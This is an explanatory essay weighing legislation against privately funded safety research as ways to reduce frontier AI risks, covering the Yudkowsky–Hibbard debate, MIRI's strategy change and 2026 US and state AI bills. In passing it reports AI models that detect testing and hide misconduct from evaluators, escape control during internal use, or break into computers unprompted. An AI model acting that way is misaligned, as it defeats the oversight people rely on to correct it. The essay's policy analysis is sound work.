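# Legislation or privately funded research: which better reduces the risks of advanced AI

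## What is being compared, and how the disagreement began

Advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale, and there are three main ways to try to prevent this. Governments can pass laws. Donors, foundations and companies can pay for AI safety research. AI companies can also set safety rules for themselves. Most people in the debate want some of each, but money, skilled people and political attention are limited, and people have argued for more than twenty years about how to divide them.

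This comparison covers two risks. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. The other is misuse for mass harm, in which a person, group or state uses AI to, for example, design a biological weapon or cripple a power grid. Both come chiefly from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. The comparison leaves out bias, privacy and job losses, which also matter but have their own literatures and largely their own laws.

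In this debate, legislation covers every rule that a state can enforce: statutes, the regulations that rest on them, and liability, which lets injured people sue for damages. Privately funded research is AI safety work paid for by donors, foundations or AI companies rather than governments. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Self-governance means safety rules that AI companies set for themselves or promise to follow, with no legal penalty for breaking them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a political outlook that often goes with self-governance, which they find in libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer. On this view, the government should enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through voluntary standards.

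The three categories overlap in practice. A law can require a company to keep its own promises, and a company that pays for safety research is governing itself to some degree. Government-funded research fits none of them, although one early contributor to the debate thought it the best option available.

### Which is better, and which needs the next dollar

"Which approach does more?" can mean which would reduce the risk more if only one of them existed. It can also mean where the next dollar, researcher or hour of a legislator's time should go, given what people are already doing.

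The answers can differ. Someone may believe that only binding law could stop a reckless company, yet give money to research because no bill has a chance of passing that year or because other donors already fund the advocacy. Someone else may think that alignment research will decide the outcome, yet fund advocacy because the research field has more money than good projects. The answer to the second question depends on what everyone else is doing, so it can change from year to year while the answer to the first stays the same. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from one person answering the first question and another answering the second.

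### Why a market supplies too little safety

Economists have two standard reasons to expect companies, left alone, to spend too little on safety.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to impose it. Suppose that a safety test costs a company $10 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which only $4 million would fall on the company itself. Running the test would leave society $90 million better off but the company $6 million worse off. Externalities are therefore an argument for law, which can require the test or make the company liable for the whole $100 million.

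The other reason is that safety knowledge is close to a public good, meaning that one company's use of it leaves no less for the others, and it is hard to exclude those who have not paid. If a method for detecting deception in AI systems would cost $30 million to discover and be worth $5 million to each of ten companies, its total value would be $50 million. But no single company would spend $30 million to gain $5 million, so each does best to wait for another to publish. The usual remedy is for someone to subsidize the research on everyone's behalf. Economists usually have governments in mind, but the argument does not determine who should pay, and philanthropy provides funding where governments do not.

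The two problems interact. A company won't use even free knowledge if applying it costs the company more than it saves. In the first example, the company would run the test without a law if research cut the price from $10 million to $3 million, but not if the price fell only to $6 million. Conversely, a law that demands safe systems achieves little if nobody knows how to build them. The early dispute was largely about which of these situations AI was in.

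### Yudkowsky's case against regulation

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a donor-funded nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its original purpose was to speed up the development of AI. Yudkowsky soon came to worry that a machine much smarter than people might destroy them, and he turned to designing what he called Friendly AI, a machine whose own goals would make it benevolent.

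Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out the theory and ended with a chapter on policy, which marked regulation with a minus sign. His main objection was that he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could check for compliance. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code built from cleanly separated parts. Programmers who understand the idea do it anyway, and the law can only force the rest to write code that looks modular. He also expected a legislature to enforce whatever sounded most plausible, which in practice meant "unbreakable" commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought such commands unworkable. He thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and he weighed that benefit against the damage the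 board would do by imposing its ideas on all the others. He preferred to trust that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky was equally critical of "relinquishment", the proposal by Bill Joy, then chief technologist at Sun Microsystems, that humanity should give up the most dangerous technologies. He argued that there was no "we" capable of making that decision, and that as computers kept getting cheaper, AI would come within reach of states and factions that had ignored the ban. He also thought delay would increase the danger, because more computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI but does not obviously make it easier to build a Friendly one.

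He recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology you want to arrive first and speeding it up. He pointed out that, unlike regulation or bans, this starts to help before its supporters have won any particular amount of political power. That is still one of the better arguments for giving to research, since a $100,000 grant pays for some research, while a campaign that falls just short of a majority may produce no law.

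### Hibbard's reply

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attacked the institute for leaving out politics. He argued that the values of the most powerful AIs would come from the organisations that owned them, rather than from the researchers who worked there. Corporations would build AIs that sought profit, and governments would build AIs that sought political and military power. He expected the danger to come from $5 billion computers rather than the $5,000 ones on researchers' desks. He thought only a public movement, acting through elected government and an agency with powers to monitor and enforce, could make such owners protect everyone else. He likened the rules he had in mind to those on pollution and on unsafe cars and household chemicals, which makes his case an externality argument, though he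 did not call it one.

Within a day, Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger is somebody doing it by accident. He argued that a company that tried to build a superhuman AI devoted to its own profits would not get rich, because it would not know how to make the AI want even that. People who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". On this view, the problem is the builders' ignorance rather than their incentives, since they would suffer the catastrophe too. He admitted that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written the same guidelines themselves.

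The point is strong, but it does not remove the externality. A builder who risks everyone's life has only their own to lose and would collect most of the gains, while the rest of humanity has no say. A builder who thinks the chances are good may take that risk knowingly.

Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's politics and rejected them all. They included the ideas that AIs are tools that amplify their users' goals, that their power grows in proportion to the amount of computing they use, and that a government employee can tell whether a design is safe by looking at it. The most important assumption was about speed. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself so quickly that it far exceeds human ability before anyone can respond. He conceded that he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if AIs were ordinary programs with large social effects.

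Hibbard agreed that this was the root of the disagreement. In a message of 26 May 2003 under the same subject line, he predicted that years or decades would separate the first intelligent machines from the runaway stage, which would give the public time to become alarmed and politicians time to act. He thought prohibition was impossible, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. But he did not want regulation yet because, he wrote, it would be counter-productive while nothing approached real intelligence.

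Yudkowsky had challenged advocates of regulation to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds of a good outcome. By his account, none had yet succeeded. Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003 with a draft rule. Any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second must have human happiness as its only initial goal, as judged by software trained to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N might be 10^15, and exempted harmless uses case by case. For enforcement he offered a strict version and a looser one. Under the strict version, only a government project, modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme, could build such machines. Powerful chips would detect when someone had linked them into a large cluster and would stop working without an inspection certificate, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate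 like the one for nuclear energy. Under the looser version, private projects could obtain licences, but would have inspectors embedded in their design teams and would have to prove their designs safe.

The draft's computing thresholds, controls on chips and resident inspectors are still part of the present debate, though its number is out of date, since a single high-end AI chip now performs about 10^15 operations per second. Its rule about happiness has not lasted. Yudkowsky argued that an AI built to that rule would destroy the world, and Hibbard himself had moved on from hard-wired recognition of emotions by 2004. Had Congress passed the draft, the law would have required a design that Hibbard gave up a year later. This clearly illustrates Yudkowsky's worry about writing technical answers into statute. It also suggests a way to avoid the problem, since the parts that lasted regulate who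 may build AI and who may inspect it without specifying its design.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the institute's newer theory still discounted politics. In May 2006 he asked Yudkowsky how a safe design would be enforced if not by government, unless the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. The question was fair, because a solution to alignment reduces no risk until the people building the most powerful systems use it.

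Each man has turned out partly right about the facts that divided them. As Hibbard predicted, frontier AI runs on computers worth billions of dollars that rich organisations own. It has also developed over years in public view, which he thought regulation needed. Yudkowsky warned that enough computing power would let people "brute-force" AI without understanding it, and developers today train their models on vast amounts of data and cannot fully explain what results. The hard takeoff has not happened, though it still could.

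### McGinnis and research at public expense

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, shared Yudkowsky's dislike of regulation but did not want to leave government out. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) discussed "twin fears", that machines would escape human control and that they would be used as weapons. He thought both were overblown, and that regulation would fail even if they were justified. He argued that no state would give up a military advantage, and that inspectors could not verify a treaty because AI research, unlike building a nuclear bomb, needs no heavy infrastructure and "can be done in a garage". The claim about infrastructure has not held up for frontier AI, as Hibbard had predicted in 2003.

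McGinnis also considered an early form of self-governance, Joy's suggestion that scientists swear an oath not to work on AI that could displace humanity. He argued that many would refuse to swear it, that governments would not let others keep it, and that private industry would pay too well for scientists to hold out. Even willing scientists, he added, could not tell in advance which discoveries would matter.

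His alternative was for the United States government to fund Friendly AI. He thought officials did not know enough to write requirements for a safe system and could not describe the goal clearly enough to offer a prize for reaching it. They could, however, let panels of scientists choose among proposals, as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine. The program would start small and expand if the grants produced results. In a footnote he distinguished his position from that of the Singularity Institute, which seemed to him to want government to stay out. He expected public money to give friendly systems a head start over less friendly ones, and better AI to benefit society broadly, for example by improving forecasts of what other new technologies would do.

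This comes close to the public-good argument, and it shows that the choice between law and research is separate from the choice between public and private money. One weakness, which McGinnis did not dwell on, is that his panels were to pick projects that advanced AI as well as making it safe, so the programme would have hastened the danger it was meant to guard against. He could accept that because he thought the danger was small. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar case for grants and also calls for green cards for computer scientists, arguing that malevolent AI is more likely to come from less free societies.

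### MIRI changes course

The institute stayed with technical research for about two decades. In 2023 it shifted its priorities, and in January 2024 MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would now probably rank above research. It explained that MIRI had grown more pessimistic that alignment research would produce results in time unless policy gave the field more years. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) added that MIRI had also become more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about an agreement between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy*, published that May, set the objective of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky was still arguing for a treaty in 2026.

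Hibbard wanted governments to license and inspect AI so that it could go ahead, whereas MIRI wants it to stop, so MIRI's position does not vindicate his. It is much closer to Joy's relinquishment, the one policy that Hibbard, Yudkowsky and McGinnis had all dismissed as unachievable. One of Yudkowsky's old objections no longer applies, because a court can enforce a ban on building a system without deciding whether the system is Friendly. His other objection, that the work would pass to whoever ignored the ban, still fully applies, and only a worldwide halt could answer it.

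MIRI's turn deserves some weight as evidence, since organisations seldom play down the work they were founded to do. But it rests on a forecast of how long alignment will take compared with how long is left, and people who make a different forecast have no reason to follow. In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before", and had set up a team for technical questions of governance. It was also doing some work in Washington, within the limits of its charitable tax status. American law restricts how much such charities may lobby, so a donor who comes to believe in legislation cannot always support it by giving to the same organisation.

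## The case for legislation

A company that releases a stronger AI model a few months before its rivals wins customers, investors and staff. If the model helps somebody make a pathogen, or its makers lose control of it, other people bear most of the harm. Competition makes this externality worse, because a company that pauses for more tests falls behind one that doesn't.

Suppose two companies are competing for $100 billion of profit. If both test their models thoroughly before release, or if neither does, they split it evenly. If only one tests, the other reaches the market first and takes $80 billion. Each company that skips the tests has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs the world $10 trillion and wipes out its own profits. If its rival tests, a company can expect $50 billion if it also tests and about $79 billion if it doesn't. If its rival skips the tests, it can expect $20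 billion if it tests and $49.5 billion if it doesn't. Each company therefore does better to skip the tests, whatever the other does. When both skip them, the world faces an expected loss of about $200 billion, and both companies can expect slightly less profit than if both had tested.

A law that requires both companies to test removes the penalty for being careful and leaves each company half a billion dollars better off. An executive can therefore sincerely ask for such a law while refusing to be the only one who tests. The numbers are invented, and a company that feared ruin enough would test without a law. But with these payoffs, it would have to put the chance of ruin above 37.5%, even if its rival was testing too.

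The rule has to cover every serious competitor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). His point holds even if carelessness brings no extra profit, since one careless company can still harm everybody. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, applied the same reasoning to independent monitors inside AI companies. He called them one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that requiring them of every company would take legislation.

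### Yudkowsky's stronger version

Yudkowsky expected regulation to do more harm than good in 2001, but he now thinks that only regulation can work and that a national law will not be enough. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control an AI far smarter than people. Engineers usually learn how to control a technology from their failures, but the first serious failure with such an AI could kill everyone.

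He then asks who should make the rules for a dangerous product. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it can hurt bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, only a treaty is enough. He puts superintelligent AI in this last group, because a data centre in Iceland could produce it just as well as one next door.

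He argues that stopping one person or company would change little because others would take their place. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him. If Google gave up AI altogether, other companies would hire its researchers and buy the chips. Preventing one coal plant makes the air a little cleaner, but ending 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the lives, because it would only delay the same disaster slightly.

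Yudkowsky's treaty would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre, the signatories would try diplomacy and, if that failed, destroy it with conventional weapons. He wants them to say so plainly in advance, so that nobody miscalculates and they never have to carry out the threat. His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war.

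If the danger depends on how carefully people build and guard their systems, a law that doesn't cover every developer can still lower the risk by making the leading companies more careful. This is more plausible for misuse, where each model that refuses to help with a weapon leaves an attacker with one fewer source of help. But if any superintelligence built with present knowledge would kill everyone, a law that covers most developers would only delay that outcome.

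How much a single country can achieve also depends on which country it is. Yudkowsky describes telling the drafters of a proposed American ban on new data centres that an AI abroad could kill people just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. American companies design most AI chips, so such a law would reach much further than a ban in Iceland.

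Amodei would accept a pause that was verifiable, "truly global" and included China, but he thinks one is unlikely, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). No such treaty exists, so Yudkowsky's version of the case has no track record, while national laws have a short one.

### How each kind of law would lower the risk

By the first week of December 2026, Congress had before it three substantial bills on frontier AI, which together used most of the tools a legislature has. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. The FRONTIER Act is a revised bill by Lori Trahan, another Democratic representative. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026),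 Hashim, Irwin and Ford found that all three share a basic structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

Disclosure laws are the mildest kind of legislation. They require a company to report serious incidents and publish its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Because a company can comply fully by truthfully reporting a dangerous model, these laws lower risk only if other people act on the information. Rivals can fix a fault that one company has discovered, staff and journalists can compare the company's conduct with its promises, and legislators can see where stricter rules are necessary.

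Mandatory testing produces information that a company might prefer not to have. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well as before release, because a company can use a model internally for months before selling it, and the model could escape control during that time. But Yudkowsky points out that the latest AIs usually detect when they are being tested and may hide misconduct from the evaluator. Tests are therefore better evidence of what a model can do, such as explain how to make a toxin, than of what it will do when it isn't being tested.

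When a regulator is unsure about a model, licensing prevents its release until an official approves it. If the government only has the power to block models, a developer can release one unless an official finds a reason to stop it and acts in time. The MONITOR Act would use licensing, and Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. The drawback is that a slow or timid regulator can hold back a safe and useful model without facing any consequences.

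Under liability, officials don't need to understand the technology beforehand, because the company looks for the cheapest precautions itself. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An AI agent may break into a stranger's computers without being told to, and courts have little experience deciding who is liable for that. The weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. In the example above, where the accident costs $10 trillion, a company worth $1 trillion would take account of at most a tenth of that. Liability also could not be enforced after an accident that killed everyone.

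The newest tool is pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. A law could slow competing companies together, so that none has to give up its lead by slowing down alone. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to address pacing directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, and so in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

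Legislators face a hard choice between limiting AI models' capabilities and limiting the inputs used to build them. Inspectors can count chips and computing time fairly easily, but a limit on these inputs restricts capabilities less over time, because better methods let developers get more from the same machines. A limit on capabilities targets what matters directly, but it requires an agreed way to measure them, and companies would have a strong incentive to make their models score badly.

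### How the three bills differ

The bills would all let a government stop a dangerous model, but they differ in who looks for the danger and what standard the model has to meet. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats, one Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
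| What a model must meet | Safety standards set by the government | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who can block it | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government |
| Direct limits on growth in capabilities | Yes, if the regulator sets them | No | No |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Government evaluators answer to the public, but the government would have to hire people whom AI companies pay extremely well. Independent organisations could recruit more freely, but if the developer chooses and pays them, they have a reason to please it. Much would therefore depend on who chooses the organisation and who can revoke its permission to work.

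The FRONTIER Act has a different gap, because it gives an official the power to block models without setting binding standards. Companies would have to guess what counts as too dangerous, and the official would have to defend each refusal on its own. The SAFE AI Act avoids this by having the government write standards first, which is partly why most of it would apply only after 18 months. Its emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as one for "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors' outline also provides for civil penalties.

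None of the three is law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen how inaction had hurt them and might cooperate.

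### Amodei's five principles

Support for strong legislation now comes from inside the industry too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five things a law on frontier AI should contain, and Stanton's article gives the details.

The first would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block commercial release, internal training or internal use through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The third would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's.

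The last two concern speed. Amodei wants a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. One version would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He also wants a law to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. But he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

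This is close to the SAFE AI Act and far beyond what Anthropic and its allies used to seek. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that safety advocates had so far concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He called these "not enough" but said they had seemed to be all that was possible. He also called for compulsory testing, and Axios presented the essay as a call for the power to block dangerous AI in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

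Anthropic would gain from some of these rules. It already admits embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden its competitors more. Careful companies would ask for binding rules if the race argument were right, but companies that wanted to use regulation to hold back their rivals would do the same. Amodei's support is therefore weak evidence for either explanation, and the proposal has to be judged on its contents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers them fairly good as a minimum. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he doubts that careful management can reduce the risks as far as Amodei supposes, and calls the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

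### Whether national law should replace state law

For most of 2026 the main obstacle to a federal bill was preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 some in Congress had tried to stop states from regulating AI without introducing federal rules instead. The 2026 drafts paired preemption with federal rules. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360 reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

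In July the draft became the original FRONTIER Act, which proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would have overridden state AI laws. In return, developers would have been required to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could have blocked unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators had still not settled who would run the tests (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

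Supporters of federal preemption argue that a company cannot easily build one model that complies with fifty sets of state rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that experience with other digital technologies has shown a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". He thinks a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws.

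This objection is stronger for small firms than for the few companies at the frontier, which can afford the lawyers. It would also matter more if the states' rules conflicted, but so far the main ones are similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have all built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A group of advocacy organisations that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders in September. Their letter urged Congress to set a strong minimum standard and leave states free to exceed it, rather than "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI, 2026). Amodei takes the same view for most areas, and Mowshowitz would allow only the narrowest preemption of frontier rules.

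Advocates of a federal minimum are now ahead, at least on paper, since none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor of Trahan's revised bill, although the two are still talking. Not all Republicans insist on preemption. Maloy of Utah praised the SAFE AI Act for leaving her state room to set its own safeguards. A federal minimum also limits the damage if Congress requires too little, because California can still require more.

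### What the laws in force have changed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't give the state power to stop a release.

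The most visible effect of SB 53 is that the large developers now publish frameworks that a court can hold them to. Several of them had voluntarily published similar policies before the law existed, so not all of the disclosure that followed is due to it.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. Before SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and a developer that fears such complaints can make its next framework vaguer.

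Fines or court orders under SB 53 are hard to find. The incident reports are confidential, and the state's first annual summary of them is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports there have been or whether anyone acted on them. The September letter to the Senate, written when the law had been in force for eight months, complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own commitments. This is the opinion of signatories who were campaigning for stricter rules, not a measurement, but it matters because a disclosure law is meant to provide that insight.

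California's government seems to think the law does too little. In November 2026 it published recommendations that include state-set baseline safety standards, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. How officials carry out the present law also matters, and *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

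New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any influence it has had so far is on companies preparing for it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to document the model and publish a summary of the material used to train it. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused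 to sign. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After only a few months, it is too early to judge whether the threat of fines has changed what companies do.

China has regulated AI before release for longer than any other country. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register its service if the service could influence public opinion. Officials have registered hundreds of services. Because of these rules, companies test their models against lists of forbidden content before launch. China's AI industry has grown quickly under the rules, which weakens the claim that requiring approval before release must destroy an AI industry. But the reviews have focused mainly on political and social content, and a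 model that avoids forbidden topics may still be able to help with a cyberattack.

No published study appears to have shown that any of these laws has made a catastrophe less likely. Showing this would be hard because such disasters happen rarely or never. Researchers could instead measure intermediate effects, such as how often a mandatory test delayed a release or led a company to add a safeguard, but most of the laws in force produce no such evidence in public. These laws also lack the strongest measures in the new bills, such as licensing and limits on growth, so their record is little guide to what those measures would achieve.

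### Objections to legislating

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, thinks it has already happened in AI. Newsweek quotes him as saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns, and that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

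Regulatory capture could burden newcomers with costs that only large companies can bear. The bills partly avoid this by focusing on frontier AI. The original FRONTIER Act set heavier duties for larger developers, and a newcomer able to spend billions of dollars on computing can afford an audit. Keeping regulators independent is harder when most of the expertise, and most of the well-paid jobs officials might take next, are in the companies. Industry could also obtain a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws, which is a good reason to treat federal law as a minimum.

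Without legislation, however, AI companies write all their own rules. Regulatory capture is a reason to expect less from a law than its sponsors promise, but it makes the law worse than none only if the law overrides something better or persuades the public that the companies are being supervised when they are not.

Others object that developers will move abroad. The European and Californian rules reduce this risk by applying to companies that offer their models there, wherever they train them, so a company that moved would still have to comply unless it also gave up its customers there. The rules work less well for models that are never sold. A developer could train one in a permissive country and use it privately for research, which is one way a loss of control might begin. Governments would then have to rely on monitoring the supply of chips, which is easier to track than the movement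 of researchers.

A related fear is that American companies would stay in the country and follow the law while China caught up. Amodei proposes combining domestic regulation with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on Chinese remote access to data centres, better protection of models against theft, and action against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He thinks this could slow China enough to let democracies pace their own AI development. It might, but a gap in any of these controls would shorten the time available, and the measures may make China less willing to sign a treaty.

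Governments may themselves be racing to build advanced AI. A state that wants AI for its armed forces has a reason to exempt its own projects from the rules, or to approve a company it depends on too easily. This objection is strongest against licensing, because licensing gives the government the final decision. An independent evaluator with the right to publish would offer some protection. On races between states, Yudkowsky replies that rivals can cooperate when each fears the outcome more than it fears the other. The White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's latest essay welcomes, are a small sign of such cooperation. A hotline can help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

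The oldest objection, which Yudkowsky raised in 2001, is that legislators do not understand the technology well enough to write useful rules. Current bills mostly avoid prescribing a design. They specify who must test, who may refuse and who may enter the premises, and leave the technical standards to specialists who can revise them. The parts of Hibbard's 2003 draft that took this approach have held up best.

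This helps, but a specialist agency still has to decide which test result justifies blocking a model, and nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI shares its developers' aims. The Bureau of AI, a website on risk management, similarly argues that the triggers for proposed emergency powers are undefined. Without a clear trigger, an official may act too late for fear of a lawsuit, or too early because of a rumour. Legislation can force companies to use the best available tests, but somebody still has to develop better ones.

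Another objection is that focusing on AI developers distracts from everyone else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on growth in AI's capabilities. They say the most neglected defence is societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack are safer whoever built the AI used in it, including developers that no law covers.

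This argument is persuasive for misuse, and it suits a world in which some powerful models will always escape regulation. It is weaker for an AI that people can no longer correct, especially if that AI keeps improving while they respond. It is also not an argument against law in general, because a government may have to pay for the defences or require hospitals and power companies to install them. Someone could agree that the next dollar should go to resilience and still believe that binding rules on developers prevent more harm overall.

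## The case for privately funded research

A regulator can order a company to run a safety test only if someone has devised the test. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would give officials time to write standards, but researchers may still not know by then how to tell an AI that shares its makers' aims from one that behaves well only while people are watching. Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher on AI risk, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A law could forbid companies to build such systems until a method exists, which is close to what MIRI wants, but someone would still have to find the method during the ban.

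Another argument for privately funded research is that knowledge spreads more easily than law. Developers anywhere can use a published method without waiting for a legislature to vote, while a statute binds only companies within reach of one government's courts. This matters most for countries whose governments are unlikely to regulate AI or sign a treaty. Developers there may still not use the method, and some safeguards are easy to leave out. For example, anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without the filters its maker recommends.

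Private donors can also act quickly, especially on small grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began large-scale grantmaking in 2026, takes an average of five days to decide on its smallest grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of donors. Its larger grants for people changing careers take about 12 days. Other private funders can take longer. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, promises decisions within three months in two of its programmes. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, was due to choose the winners of two AI safety programmes in the summer of 2026 but had announced none by November.

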